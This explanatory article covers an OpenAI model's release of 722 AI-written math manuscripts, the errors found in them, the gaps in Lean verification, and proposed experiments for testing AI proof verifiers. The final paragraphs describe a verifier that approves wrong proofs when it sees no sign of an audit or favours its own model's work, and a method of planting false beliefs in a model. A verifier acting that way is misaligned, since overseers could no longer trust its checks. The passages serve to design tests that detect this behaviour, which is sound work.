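An unreleased OpenAI model has produced mathematical work faster than people can check it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 of the model's manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results on open problems. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI had been more cautious two months earlier, when all ten arguments in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had a Lean certificate.

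OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. OpenAI said an internal audit found the problem, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts.

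The three withdrawals in 722 count only errors that somebody had noticed within a day, so they don't give an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but also expects some possibly serious errors among the proofs without Lean verification. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

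The share of accepted results that are wrong also depends on how many attempts failed. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If, for illustration, the model solved 300 of them and the company's checks wrongly accepted 2% of the other 3,700, then 74 of the 374 accepted results would be wrong, or about a fifth. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help outsiders do this calculation with real figures.

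Asking another model to check a result doesn't settle much. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that GPT-5.6 Sol labelled one prominent result "a serious hallucination". Only an expert audit could show whether that rejection was correct. A colleague of hers had found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible, so pointing out an error to him might not have helped either.

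Formal checking provides the strongest evidence here, but it has gaps. Somebody has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted of the ten earlier results. The formal proof can also differ from the one in the paper. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge examined OpenAI's earlier solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem (not one of the 722 manuscripts) and found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the paper's argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks that the code does prove the result, but it isn't evidence that the paper's argument is correct.

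Formalisation can also be a huge task. The research organisation Epoch AI cites an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised.

OpenAI has since brought in more outside experts. In late October it claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists will examine the proof, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis. The company is withholding another claimed proof, which is 1,147 pages long, until a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

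### Experiments that could decide it

One possible experiment hides labels that already exist. Researchers would train a verifier only on easy problems, record its verdicts on harder ones before looking at the answers, and report false acceptances and false rejections separately for each level of difficulty. If the false acceptance rate stays near 5% from school problems to research problems, extrapolating to slightly harder problems is reasonable, but not if the rate climbs to 30%. Researchers could also give the verdicts to non-experts to test whether the verifier helps people who can't grade the work themselves.

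First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, came close to this design. Eleven mathematicians set ten research problems and kept their unpublished solutions encrypted until the deadline. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that, in the organisers' own trials, models including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently offered proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. OpenAI's internal model seems to have done better. After consulting experts, the company considered at least five of its proofs likely to be correct. OpenAI had used ChatGPT to help with verification, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* says that one submission the company had been confident in was wrong. Today's models are much stronger, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. A repeat would need hundreds of problems and a stated probability for each proof.

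Planted errors test the verifier more directly, as in McAleese and colleagues' work with inserted bugs. They should include kinds that graders tend to miss. The solver should write the text that follows each error so that the verifier can't detect a change of author.

Researchers could also plant a false belief by training one copy of a model on a false lemma, much as Davidson and colleagues trained models on invented facts. That copy would then write proofs that use the lemma. One verifier would start from the same copy and another from an unaltered copy. The difference in how often they wrongly accept proofs would measure the harm from the shared belief.

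A later audit would be the natural test for work like the 722 manuscripts. The model would state a probability that each result is correct before anyone checked it, and experts would then examine a random sample of the results it accepted. The sample has to exclude results with Lean proofs, which are unrepresentative because attempts to formalise a wrong proof tend to fail. If experts checked 60 results and found no errors, the true error rate among accepted results without Lean proofs would be below about 5% with 95% confidence.

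Testing for strategic approval requires comparing a verifier's behavior across settings. Researchers could show it the same wrong solutions in a format that resembles a benchmark and in the middle of ordinary work with no sign of an audit. They could also vary whether the prompt attributes the solutions to the verifier's own model. A verifier that accepts many more wrong solutions during ordinary work would fail the test, even if it scored well in the benchmark format.
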